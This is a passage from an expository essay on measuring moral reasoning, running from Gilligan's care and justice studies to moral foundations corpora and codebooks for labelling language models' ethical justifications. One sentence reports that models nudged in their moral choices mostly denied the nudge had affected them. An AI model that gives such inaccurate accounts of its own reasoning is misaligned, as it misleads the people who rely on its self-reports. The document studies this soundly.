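A defender of Gilligan can reply that choosing the dilemma is part of the orientation. Someone who sees life in terms of relationships will notice, remember and describe relationship problems. One person may describe a friend's shoplifting as a question of loyalty, while another describes it as theft. If so, controlling for the type of dilemma removes some of the difference that Gilligan wanted to measure. The 1992 thesis is especially open to this reply because its definition of a care conflict closely resembles its definition of a care judgment.

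Giving everyone the same problem avoids the difficulty. In the first study of the 1996 thesis, 60 students read six short descriptions of dilemmas and listed the issues they saw. Men listed 49% of the care-based issues and women 51%. The students largely repeated what the descriptions had told them. For a dilemma about whether to help someone, over a third of the issues they listed were about caring for others.

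In the second study, 30 students reasoned about three fuller cases and Kohlberg's dilemmas. Women gave more care-based reasons overall, but the difference was significant for only one case, about whether to obey one's parents' house rules or move out. Wark had chosen that case because the person who first reported it had used care and justice reasoning equally. Of all the cases in the study, it most resembles Gilligan's ambiguous drawing, and its results fit her theory best.

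The third study returned to people's own experiences but specified the types of dilemma to recall. Each of 80 students described two prosocial and two antisocial dilemmas and answered two of Kohlberg's. Wark found no gender difference in orientation, and no student had the same score on all six dilemmas. Across the three studies combined, women tended to consider helping dilemmas more significant than men did, which gives some support to the idea that people differ in which problems they notice.

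Jaffee and Hyde combined the results of many studies in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*. Women scored higher on care by 0.28 of a standard deviation, and men scored higher on justice by 0.19. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both sexes, a randomly chosen woman would score higher on care than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time. This difference is real but a poor basis for labelling anyone. The study features they examined explained only 16% of the variation in the care results and 17% in the justice results, so these features don't show that the choice of dilemma accounts for the whole gap. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* reports that women also score higher on the care scale of a moral foundations questionnaire, where everyone answers the same items.

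Gilligan disagreed with Walker's conclusion, arguing that other studies had found that men define and resolve moral problems mainly through justice, while women focus on care. Her argument supports the claim about orientations better than the one about Kohlberg's scores. According to EBSCO's *Women's psychology according to Carol Gilligan*, she later extended the theory to people of all genders in *In a Human Voice* (2023). But Wark's results count against the claim that each person has one predominant orientation, and they do so for both sexes, so dropping the link with gender doesn't solve that problem.

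### A scale with fixed vignettes

*The moral justification scale* (2000) describes an attempt to measure the two orientations without interviews or raters. Everyone responds to the same six vignettes: two about justice, two about care and two about both. Care and justice are scored separately, so a person can score high on both. Expert judges who assessed whether the scale measured what it was meant to were generally favourable. Neither score was significantly related to a measure of people's wish to look good.

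This design removes the confound in Gilligan and Attanucci's study, but the scores are not very precise. Cronbach's alpha, the measure of internal consistency used for the Defining Issues Test, was 0.75 for care and 0.64 for justice. Scores from a retest about two weeks later correlated with the original scores at 0.61 for care and 0.69 for justice. These correlations are themselves uncertain. The paper reports the 0.69 as significant at the 5% level, and if it didn't also reach the 1% level, only about a dozen people can have taken the retest. The scale may be adequate for comparing large groups, but it is too unreliable to classify an individual as having a care orientation.

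### Giving every model the same mixture

Language models can produce the same confound without anyone choosing a dilemma. Suppose two models reason identically. In both, 80% of considerations are care-based when a user asks about a friend in trouble, compared with 20% when a user asks about cheating. One model runs in a companionship app, where eight in ten moral questions are about friends in trouble and the rest are about cheating. The other runs in a compliance office, where the proportions are reversed. A researcher who coded their conversations would get average care scores of 68% and 32%. That gap comes entirely from what users ask about, and it is a little wider than the one between women and men in Wark's 1992 study.

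Every model should therefore face the same problems. The set should include problems that clearly invite care, problems that clearly invite justice and problems that could go either way, because a set of only cheating problems would make both models look like justice reasoners. Researchers are likely to learn most about the models from the last group, as they did about people from the dilemma about moving out. They should report scores for each type separately, because a single average depends on how many problems of each type they included.

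The wording of a problem matters too. Wark's students mostly saw the issues that the descriptions presented, and a model may do the same. Coders can guard against this by coding the prompt with the same categories as the answer, then checking which considerations the model added. If the doctor's question already says that the partner is in danger, point 3 is weak evidence about the model's priorities.

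Gilligan's point about noticing problems should be tested separately. A researcher could give every model the same loosely described situation and ask what is at stake before asking what to do. A model may point out a care issue in its first answer but give it no weight in its second. In Wark's third study, people rated Kohlberg's dilemmas as involving more care than justice, but then reasoned about them mainly in terms of justice.

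### A rule for the caring doctor

Even with a well-chosen set of problems, raters must decide how to code sentences such as "A caring doctor would first urge him to tell her himself" (point 4). This sentence has at least three plausible codes, and a little more text could have shown which was right.

| Code | Why the doctor should urge him first | Wording that would support the code |
|---|---|---|
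| Care | It responds to what the patient and his partner need from each other | "He will need support, and they have to be able to talk afterwards." |
| Virtue | It is what a doctor of good character does | "Anything less would be cowardly." |
| Means to a good outcome | It makes a good result more likely | "She is more likely to get treatment if she hears it from him." |

Lyons's definition would make all three care, since it includes both relationships and other people's welfare. A codebook that keeps them apart, and wants a single code for point 4, has to settle the matter by convention:

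1. Code the reason that the text gives for the action. Ignore the topic of the case, and don't supply a reason that the text leaves out.
2. If the text says the action will bring about a better result, code it as a means to a good outcome.
3. If the text appeals to a particular person's needs or to the state of a relationship, code it as care.
4. If the text appeals only to what a good, kind or caring person would do, code it as virtue.
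5. If the text gives more than one of these reasons, record each of them. If it gives none, write "no reason given".

Under this rule, point 4 is coded as virtue, because "caring" describes the doctor and the sentence doesn't say what the patient or his partner needs, or what will happen if the patient tells her himself. A care ethicist could fairly object that urging the patient to speak first only makes sense out of concern for the couple. That may be true, but the rater would have to infer that concern, and another rater could just as easily infer that the aim was a better medical result.

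## Labelling by moral foundations

A coder who can choose only between care and justice has nowhere to put a complaint about a traitor, a disobedient child or a desecrated church. Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed moral foundations theory to cover these concerns too. They hold that people make moral judgments mostly by quick intuition, and that the intuitions come in a few basic kinds, called foundations. The original list has five:

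- **Care:** protecting others from suffering and cruelty.
- **Fairness:** justice, rights and reciprocity.
- **Loyalty:** standing by one's group and not betraying it.
- **Authority:** respecting leaders, rank and tradition.
- **Sanctity (or purity):** keeping the body and sacred things from contamination.

Care and fairness are called the "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three are called "binding" because they hold groups together. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the theory's best-known finding, that American liberals put most weight on the individualizing foundations while conservatives value all five more equally.

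### One foundation, several theories

Haidt offered the foundations as an alternative to explaining people's judgments by theories such as utilitarianism, so the two sets of labels are unlikely to match. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people share each foundation's concerns, shows how badly they fit. The items below are paraphrased from the copy in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025). The matches in the last column are only rough.

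| Item | Foundation | Nearest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone suffered emotionally | Care | Utilitarian |
| Killing a human being can never be right | Care | Deontological |
| Compassion is the most crucial virtue | Care | Virtue-based or care-based |
| Whether someone was denied their rights | Fairness | Deontological |
| Laws should above all treat everyone fairly | Fairness | Social contract |
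| It is wrong that rich children inherit a lot and poor children nothing | Fairness | A view about outcomes |

A utilitarian who would push one stranger off the footbridge to save five has to disagree with the item about killing, which lowers their care score even if their only motive is concern for the five. A care score therefore mixes concern for everyone's welfare with rejection of harm, two attitudes that Kahane and colleagues found to be independent among the public.

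The two raters who disagreed about the doctor's answer would probably both label the harm to the partner (point 3) as care, because they would no longer have to decide whether the harm is one bad outcome among others or the basis of a duty. But they could now disagree about the promise (point 1). They could label it as loyalty to the patient, as fairness because the patient has a right to confidentiality, or as authority because the profession has rules.

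Foundation scores are also only weakly related to which arguments people accept. Trups-Kalne and Dimdins (2017), in *Relation between Social Conservatism, Moral Competence, Moral Orientations*, gave the questionnaire to two samples of about 350 Latvians, who also rated arguments written for each of Kohlberg's stages. Care scores correlated with support for Stage 5 arguments at 0.07 and 0.06, and with support for Stage 6 arguments at 0.09 and 0.19. The strongest correlation was between the binding foundations and support for Stage 3 arguments, at 0.19 and 0.26.

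### Labelling tweets and comments

Foundations have a big practical advantage over theories because people have already labelled a lot of text with them. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, collected 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, #MeToo and Hurricane Sandy. Moral language is rare in ordinary tweets, so they mostly chose tweets whose wording resembled the vocabulary of a foundation. As a result, moral language is more common in the corpus than on Twitter generally.

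At least three raters labelled each tweet, marking the positive and negative sides of each foundation separately (care and harm, for instance) or marking the tweet as non-moral. The raters were undergraduates who attended repeated training sessions. Early on they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed a label, but Hoover and colleagues told them not to use shortcuts that would raise agreement by overriding their own judgment. The coding guide in *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a Chinese counterpart, similarly warns against "fabricating agreement".

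More training might not have helped much. *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* describes six studies in which how detailed the coders' training was made little difference to reliability. Coders reached acceptable agreement with simplified training that had them treat foundations as quick intuitions.

Trager and colleagues later built the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, in which six trained coders labelled 17,885 comments from 12 forums about politics and everyday moral problems. For a third collection, 654 online workers labelled news passages. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) calculated agreement for all three. The table also gives each foundation's share of the Twitter annotations, taken from *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026).

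| Foundation | Share of Twitter annotations | Agreement: Twitter | Agreement: Reddit | Agreement: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 19% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Loyalty | 14% | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 14% | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Sanctity | 9% | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

These figures are a version of kappa called PABAK, which adjusts for how common a label is. For a yes-or-no label, PABAK is twice the rate at which pairs of raters agree, minus one, so 0.70 means 85% agreement. Ordinary kappa is much lower for the rare foundations, because raters who almost always answer "no" would agree most of the time by chance. For the positive side of purity, Hoover and colleagues report kappas of 0.10 to 0.28 across the seven topics and PABAKs of 0.76 to 0.98.

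Their conclusion that agreement is reasonably high once they adjust for rarity is too generous. In the tweets about protests in Baltimore, PABAK for respect for authority was 0.85, so pairs of raters agreed about 92% of the time. But nearly all of that agreement was on tweets that nobody had marked as showing respect for authority. Kappa was −0.01, meaning that when one rater did mark a tweet, the others were no more likely than chance to mark it too.

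Rarity doesn't explain every low kappa. A majority of raters found respect for authority in only 5% of the Black Lives Matter tweets, with a kappa of 0.54, but found degradation, the negative side of purity, in 19% of the #MeToo tweets, with a kappa of only 0.28. Perhaps people tweeting about authority used plainer words for it. Raters also struggled to say whether a text was moral at all. Skorski and Landowska's PABAK for "any moral content" was just 0.34 on Twitter and 0.38 on Reddit. About half the tweets were non-moral by majority vote, so the Twitter figure couldn't be inflated by many easy "no" answers.

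Some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between raters. Ren and colleagues trained one classifier on the Twitter labels alone and another on the labels plus the identity of the rater who supplied each one. Adding the rater's identity raised the average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100. The gain was largest for purity (56.3 to 72.9) and smallest for fairness (69.7 to 74.9). Random mistakes by raters would not have produced this improvement. However, different raters labelled different sets of tweets, so a rater's identity may also have given the classifier some information about the topic.

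The raters' own values may partly explain these differences. Hoover and colleagues list 13 raters, ten of them liberal to some degree. On the questionnaire's 0-to-5 scale, the 13 raters averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity. Later users of the released data count 23 raters. Someone who doesn't regard purity as a moral matter may be less likely to notice when the writer of a tweet does. Hoover and colleagues had not yet tested such ideas, but they published the raters' scores so that others could.

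### Estimating the truth from raters who disagree

Researchers usually grade a language model's labels against the majority vote of human raters. Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, compared models with human raters on the Reddit corpus and ranked GPT-4 first among the models. Skorski and Landowska object that the strict majority rule in that comparison kept the clearer cases and dropped the subtle ones. Another common rule counts a foundation as present if any rater marked it, so it treats every careless mark as correct.

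Skorski and Landowska instead treated the true label as unknown and estimated it together with each rater's habits:

1. Assume that each text either expresses the foundation or doesn't, and that nobody observes which.
2. Give each rater two error rates, one for missing the foundation when it is present and one for marking it when it is absent. Start from a weak assumption that raters are right more often than wrong.
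3. Find the error rates, the frequency of the foundation and the probable true labels that together best explain all the annotations.
4. Add the language model as one more rater and estimate its error rates in the same way.

Suppose a foundation is present in 10% of texts, and three raters each catch it half the time and mark it wrongly 5% of the time. If one of them marks a text and the other two don't, the two possibilities have these weights:

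- present: 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0125
- absent: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0406

The probability that the foundation is present is 0.0125 ÷ (0.0125 + 0.0406), or about 24%. With two marks, it rises to 85%. A majority rule would record only "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second.

The study applied the method to more than 250,000 annotations by about 700 people, covering the tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all since superseded. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a rater's accuracy when a foundation is present and when it is absent. By this measure, the models typically ranked in the top quarter of raters. On average, they missed a foundation that was present 19.4% of the time, compared with 52.7% for people, and marked one that was absent 16.1% of the time, compared with 10.1%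 for people.

Coders can agree often and still miss most instances of a foundation if they all rarely mark it. On Reddit, PABAK for sanctity was 0.83, the highest in the table and equivalent to about 91% agreement, but the average coder missed sanctity an estimated 55% of the time.

The models' advantage is less clear if a researcher needs the labels they assign to be correct. Claude missed care in only 7% of the tweets that expressed it, but marked it in 36% of those that didn't. If 30 of every 100 tweets expressed care, Claude would label about 28 of them correctly and another 25 wrongly, so nearly half its care labels would be mistakes. An average human rater would find only 15 of the 30 but wrongly label only about 5 others, so three in four of the rater's care labels would be correct. Claude still has the higher balanced accuracy, at 78% compared with 71% for the average rater.

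The rankings also have exceptions. On Reddit, DeepSeek and Llama were at the 14th percentile for detecting any moral content and at the 43rd for fairness. A perfect percentile on Reddit means that a model beat six people.

Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to review posts where a model had found much more moral content than the human raters. The expert sided with the model in the vast majority of cases. One published example, similar to the doctor's case, is a comment that condemns a therapist for apparently passing on a confidence. No human rater found any moral language in it, which must be a mistake, since the comment calls the behaviour immoral. Claude marked all five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It included sanctity on the ground that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred. If one broken confidence gets all five labels, readers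 can't tell from them what the commenter objected to.

### The questionnaire and its revision

The standard Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. In half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone was cruel, is to deciding what is right or wrong. In the other half, they agree or disagree with a statement. A person's score for a foundation is the sum or average of their six answers.

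Many people have taken the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), so a model's scores can be compared with human ones. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses a reference sample of 1,282 Norwegians. As the theory predicts, their care and fairness scores correlated with each other (0.61), as did their scores on the three binding foundations (0.64 to 0.67), while correlations between the two sets of foundations were weaker (0.08 to 0.37).

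The scales for individual foundations are less internally consistent. In Trups-Kalne and Dimdins's two samples, Cronbach's alpha was lowest for fairness (0.52 and 0.50) and highest for sanctity (0.78 and 0.73). Fairness probably scored low because its items cover both rights and inheritance, and people who care about rights don't always object to unequal inheritance.

A 2023 revision by Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues deals with part of this problem by splitting fairness into equality, which concerns equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns rewarding people according to merit or contribution. As *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) explains, it has 36 items covering six foundations, and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. The revision can distinguish someone who wants equal pay from someone who wants the harder worker to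 earn more, but it can't tell whether someone supports equal pay because they think workers have a right to it or because they think it makes people happier.

### When a language model answers

In one of the early studies of this kind, Abdulhai and colleagues gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to language models in 2023. The models scored high on care and fairness, and prompts could shift their scores towards other foundations. Researchers have since asked whether the scores measure the same thing in models as in people.

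The usual way to check a questionnaire's structure is factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people tend to answer alike. It needs a large sample of individuals who differ from one another. Jung and colleagues, who tested 17 models, decided against it because it isn't clear what would count as a sample of individuals. A thousand answers from one model don't come from a thousand respondents, and if the model plays a thousand characters, its answers may reveal more about the characters than about the model. Jung and colleagues report that when other researchers ran factor analyses on models' answers to personality questionnaires, the factors looked arbitrary and didn't match the human ones.

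Correlations between foundation scores are a cruder check, and the results conflict. *LLM Ethics Benchmark* (2025) reports correlations of 0.78 between care and fairness and 0.70 between authority and sanctity, similar to those in people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* used short descriptions of wrongdoing instead of the questionnaire and reports no strong correlation between care and fairness. Even a clear result would not show whether the questionnaire's 30 items belong in five groups.

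Consistency is easier to test. Jung and colleagues gave each item separately, then reworded it, reversed the order of the answer options, or changed the colon after "Your answer" to a question mark. These are the percentages of answers that stayed exactly the same for four of the models:

| | Reworded item | Reversed options | Changed punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74 | 71 | 96 |
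| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 40 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41 | 55 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 62 | 67 |

The rewording results are better than they look, because people change their answers too. Jung and colleagues gave both wordings to 144 Americans, and no model fell below the human range on this questionnaire. Changes after the options are reversed are a more serious problem, because the meaning stays the same. Llama 3.3 changed few answers in response to punctuation, so most of its changes after the reversal were probably due to the order. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a third of its answers after a punctuation change, which suggests that its answers vary a good deal from one run to the next. Requiring an exact match on a six-point scale is also a strict test, and a foundation's average could stay fairly steady even when individual answers change.

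Scores can also shift with the role or language the user chooses. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer the questionnaire repeatedly and found large shifts when they took on a persona. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), the same models gave different profiles across six languages. Care stayed relatively high in most languages, while the other foundations varied substantially. The researchers therefore treat the questionnaire as a supplement and base their main conclusions on the models' decisions.

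Models are steadier when the prompt is fixed. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) had six models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 90 vignettes, five times each. Their main measure of stability, an intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. It varied far more by foundation, with Grok 3 scoring 0.90 on sanctity and Gemini 0.05 on loyalty. A low figure may just mean that a model gave similar ratings to all the vignettes about a foundation.

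### Questionnaire scores and free text

A model that scores high on care should presumably show more concern in its ordinary answers for people who might be hurt. Jung and colleagues tested something close to this by asking 16 of the models for advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, each of which they had linked to one foundation. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured a given action, and its judgments matched human ones on 88 of 100 sampled answers. A model's score was the share of its advice that agreed with the foundation.

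The models' ranks on the questionnaire had weak positive or negative correlations with their ranks on the advice for all five foundations. Jung and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire doesn't reflect how models behave. Its scores did relate to those on other questionnaires much as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on authority also scored higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (a correlation of 0.43). With only 17 models, though, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

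The advice test has problems that make its failure hard to interpret. In one dilemma, a usually gentle dog has seriously injured a child, and advising the owner to put the dog down counts as the caring answer. A model that recommended a muzzle and a trainer out of concern for both child and dog would lose care points. The models also gave rather similar advice. Their fairness scores ranged only from 0.59 to 0.71, and several models' scores varied by 0.05 or more between runs, so their ranks were partly due to chance, which pushes any correlation towards zero.

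The test also used only verdicts. Oliver and colleagues instead examined the one-sentence justifications that their models gave for each rating. They used software to decide which foundation each sentence expressed and compared the result with the foundation that the vignette was meant to violate. The software reached 88% accuracy, but the researchers had used the intended answers in the labelling. When a simple keyword count gave the intended answer, they kept that label, and they trained a classifier on those sentences to label the rest. They also report that the software recognized 93% of sanctity justifications overall, but only 22% to 40% for each model separately. These figures can't both be right if they describe the same labels.

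Neither group directly compared a model's questionnaire scores with its free answers. That would require giving the model the questionnaire, collecting its answers to a separate set of problems, and having raters who don't know the scores code the foundations in those answers. Oliver and colleagues cite two earlier studies. Nunes and colleagues found that models' questionnaire scores did not correlate with their ratings of vignettes, and Ji and colleagues found that neither measure predicted which of two moral statements a model would choose. However, Jung and colleagues summarize the Nunes study as finding "reasonable validity but low reliability", so that study is weak support for either view.

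We shouldn't expect models' choices to match their questionnaire answers more closely than people's do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a questionnaire about general values, such as benevolence and tradition, with choices in concrete scenarios. The average correlation was 0.32 for language models and 0.41 for people. The study didn't measure moral foundations, but the small gap suggests that some of the mismatch comes from asking abstract questions, for both models and people.

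### For and against foundations

The best argument for labelling by foundations is that researchers already have data from large human samples and tens of thousands of texts, each labelled by several raters. The studies of language models discussed so far include no comparable collection for theory labels. Foundations also suit mention claims, which a rater can often check without reconstructing an argument.

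*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that each foundation corresponds to a distinct direction in a model's internal activity, and that the arrangement of these directions resembles human moral perception. Strengthening or weakening a direction changed the model's moral behaviour in predictable ways. This is better evidence than questionnaire answers that models distinguish between foundations such as loyalty and care. It doesn't show that a foundation score measures a stable trait, and models may well have equally clear directions for concerns that aren't on Haidt's list.

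Researchers still disagree about which concerns belong on the list. The 2023 revision expanded it from five to six, and Oliver and colleagues, who included liberty among their vignettes, cite doubts about the questionnaire's structure even when it is used on people. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, by Malik, Youk and colleagues, presents a rival tool for labelling text, based on a theory that treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate. A researcher who switched tools could get a different moral profile from the same answers.

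Moral foundations leave out the part of an argument that distinguishes one ethical theory from another, which is the more serious objection to using them to assign theory labels. Raters could all agree that the doctor's answer expresses care and still not know whether the model would break the promise whenever doing so prevented slightly more harm.

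## Writing a codebook for language model answers

Moral foundations don't distinguish between ethical theories, so researchers who want theory labels usually write their own codebook. They have to decide how many categories to use, whether those categories are theories or considerations, how much text a label covers, whether a text can have several labels, and what to do with answers that fit several categories or none.

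Four studies made these choices differently. Samway and colleagues sorted reasoning into the 16 rationales of their MoralLens scheme. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked models to explain their moral choices and interpreted the explanations with three existing typologies. In *Conscience conflict?*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) gave five models six long dilemmas, ten times each, and had one person tag the 300 justifications. In *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs*, Mahajan (2025) used software to compare 90 answers with sentences and word lists typical of eleven ethical frameworks.

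| | Text labelled | Categories | Labels per text | Mixed or empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samway and colleagues | Whole reasoning trace or explanation | 16 rationales under two theories | One or more, in order of relevance | "Other" if no rationale fits; refusals prompted again |
| Neuman and colleagues | Explanations of choices and of the model's general approach | Two theories, five foundations, six stages | No fixed number | "No choice" for refusals |
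| Hota and Jokinen | Whole justification | Seven frameworks or styles | One | A "conflict" tag |
| Mahajan | Sentences, combined into a profile | Eleven frameworks | A share for each framework | No separate category |

### How many categories

A scheme with two theories has no label for the caring doctor (point 4 of the running example). A longer list doesn't help if it comes from dilemmas that raise different considerations. Samway and colleagues drew their 16 rationales from answers to driving dilemmas, which involve no promises, so their list has no rationale for the doctor's promise (point 1). Two of their eight deontological rationales, "Animal Rights" and "Favor Humans", should almost never occur, because the vignettes vary only the gender, age, social status, fitness and number of the people involved.

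Adding categories also gives raters more distinctions to disagree about. Hota and Jokinen have separate tags for utilitarianism and pragmatism, but their definition of pragmatism includes minimizing harm. They also separate deontology from justice. In their published examples, the annotator tagged one objection to a biased algorithm as deontological and another as justice-based, though both appeal to fairness and responsibility. A category is worth adding only if the codebook's author can write down how it differs from the most similar category. Trying the list on a few dozen answers will show which categories are missing and which never occur.

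### One label or several

Giving each answer a single label makes the answers easy to count, but it can exaggerate small differences between them. In one of Hota and Jokinen's dilemmas, a maid of honour learns through her government job that the groom is an embezzler. Two of the justifications for telling the bride are nearly interchangeable, but the annotator tagged the first as virtue ethics and the second as care ethics. The first was that silence would betray the bride's trust and that her well-being came first. The second was that a marriage built on lies would harm her and that honesty between friends matters more than the law.

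Hota and Jokinen conclude that the models have no consistent ethical orientation, because the labels on their answers change sharply from one dilemma to the next. Some of this inconsistency may come from the one-label rule. Suppose a model's answer to one dilemma rests 55% on duty and 45% on care, and its answer to another rests 45% on duty and 55% on care. The reasoning has barely changed, but the label has switched from deontological to care-based. Hota and Jokinen acknowledge that relying on one annotator makes the coding subjective, and recommend using several.

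A single label can hide part of a model's reasoning even when the model chooses the label itself. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), five models answered 100 scenarios and picked one of six framework labels for each answer. In the standard trolley case, GPT-5.5 labelled its answer utilitarian, but it also gave the Kantian argument that the one worker is not used as a means as directly as in other versions of the case.

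Madur also found that switching on a model's reasoning mode changed its chosen label in 9% to 19% of scenarios, but its verdict in only 1% to 9%. Part of this difference is probably noise, because even with the settings unchanged, the labels varied across three runs on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, compared with 0 to 7 for the verdicts. A choice among six labels also has more ways to change than a choice between two verdicts, so the difference does not by itself show that reasoning changes models' justifications more than their decisions.

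Raters don't have to choose a single theory if the codebook allows several labels per answer. *One Model, Many Morals* takes this approach, prompting an LLM judge (a language model used as a rater) to identify which frameworks a piece of reasoning emphasizes. One of the options is moral relativism, the view that moral truth depends on culture or the individual. It would be better to code relativism separately, because it is a view about the status of moral claims and someone could combine it with almost any of the other options.

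### Whole answers, steps or sentences

A label for a whole answer doesn't show which words it is based on. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* labels each step of the reasoning, which can show that a model started with one framework, moved to others and returned to the first at the end. Coding single sentences gives even more detail, but raters then have to decide whether neighbouring sentences belong together, such as those about the promise and the loss of trust in the doctor's answer.

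In *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset of hate speech labelled by moral foundation, annotators highlighted only the words that supported each label, and the researchers encouraged them not to use the same words for more than one label. This is useful because it makes disagreements easier to diagnose. It also reveals when agreement is partly luck, as when two raters both write "care" but highlight different sentences.

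The second half of the rule would also reduce double counting. In one example from Samway and colleagues, a model chose to save two homeless people over two executives because the homeless might lack the resources to recover from an injury. The judge recorded this reason as both "Save the Underprivileged" and "Save the Vulnerable", so it counted twice towards deontology.

### Theories or considerations

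Considerations are easier to code than theories because a rater doesn't have to work out what the writer thinks is morally basic. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) uses ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, keeping promises, justice, reparation and gratitude, most of which resemble W. D. Ross's basic duties. When annotators judge an action wrong, they select one or more principles to explain why. The two raters who disagreed about the doctor's answer could both select promise-keeping for point 1 and harm for point 3. But they would need an extra rule, because the scheme codes only reasons why an action is wrong, and the doctor's answer also gives reasons for acting.

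A text can also mention a consideration that doesn't affect its final choice. In one of the published MoralLens examples, a model choosing between an elderly woman and an elderly man discussed their future contributions and possible dependents, then set both aside. It saved the woman because society has tended to put women first. The judge recorded "Max Future Contribution" and "Max Dependents", both consequentialist, but not the reason that settled the choice. Raters can avoid this by noting whether each consideration is used to justify the choice or is set aside.

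Such notes can only describe what the text says, and a model's account of its own choice may be wrong. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, added sentences to prompts to nudge models towards one option, but these sometimes significantly shifted choices the opposite way. When asked about such cases afterwards, the models identified the nudge but denied 78% of the time that it had affected them.

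### Why counting words isn't enough

Software can search thousands of answers for words associated with each theory, but models differ in how much philosophical vocabulary they use. Madur searched models' reasoning traces for terms such as "utilitarian" and "categorical imperative". All 298 traces from DeepSeek-V3.1 contained at least one such term, but only 25 of 286 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Claude tended to put the same ideas in plainer words, such as respecting a person's autonomy. Its developer's interface also returned only short, summary-like traces. A word search can mislabel an answer that names a theory in order to reject it, such as "A utilitarian would push him, but that would be murder."

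Mahajan's method combines a word search with a comparison of meanings:

1. Split the answer into sentences and use a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning.
2. Compare these numbers with those for three to five typical sentences from each of the eleven frameworks, and keep the closest matches.
3. Add each framework's score from the word lists, multiplied by 0.4.
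4. Rescale the eleven totals so that they add up to 1.

One of Mahajan's three dilemmas is close to the doctor's case, as it sets disclosing a contagious disease against protecting privacy. The method would have trouble classifying the sentence about the loss of trust in doctors (point 2). That sentence mentions a promise and an effect, so it would probably resemble typical sentences from both deontology and utilitarianism, whatever its role in the argument. The method also counts every word on the consequentialism list towards utilitarianism, which is only one form of consequentialism.

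The resulting profiles are hard to tell apart. Mahajan used entropy to measure how evenly each answer's score was spread over the eleven frameworks. Equal shares would give 3.46 bits, and the three models averaged 2.80, 2.81 and 2.83. Mahajan interprets high entropy as a sign of more nuanced reasoning, but it could also be high because the typical sentences for different frameworks are similar.

Mahajan then had an algorithm sort the answers into three groups, and named them "balanced integration", "rule-based conservatism" and "contextual pragmatism". Groups formed without the word lists partly matched these, scoring 0.475 on an index where 1 means identical groups and 0 means a match no better than chance. This suggests that the answers differ in some fairly stable way. But the models also differed in how long and elaborate their reasoning was, and a grouping made without human labels can't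 show that the differences are ethical. Mahajan chose the weight of 0.4 because it gave clear and consistent groups, which isn't evidence that the labels are right.

### MoralLens in detail

Samway and colleagues' study is much larger, and its categories are easier to inspect. They tested 85 models on 640 vignettes, usually five times each, and collected more than 425,000 responses. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the reasoning and listed the rationales it found, most relevant first, with an average of 1.72 per response.

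The researchers summarize the rationales with CDGap, the consequentialist share minus the deontological share. It runs from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist). The first rationale the judge lists counts fully, the second counts half, the third counts a third, and so on. If the judge lists "Max Number of Lives" and then "Egalitarianism", the consequentialist share is two thirds and the deontological share is one third, so CDGap is +0.33. If it lists them in the opposite order, CDGap is −0.33. Equal weights would give 0 in both cases.

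The table gives the average CDGap by topic and how strongly the models favoured the larger group when the groups differed in size (1 means they always favoured it).

| | Verdict first | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| CDGap, all vignettes | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| CDGap, age | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| CDGap, gender | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| CDGap, social status | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| CDGap, fitness | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Preference for the larger group | 0.64 | 0.79 |

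Reasoning before the verdict was more deontological than explanations after it on all four topics. Order wasn't the only difference between the two conditions, because the researchers also changed a heading in the prompt from "Scratchpad" to "Reasoning" when they asked for the verdict first. With the old heading, most models still reasoned first when asked for the verdict first.

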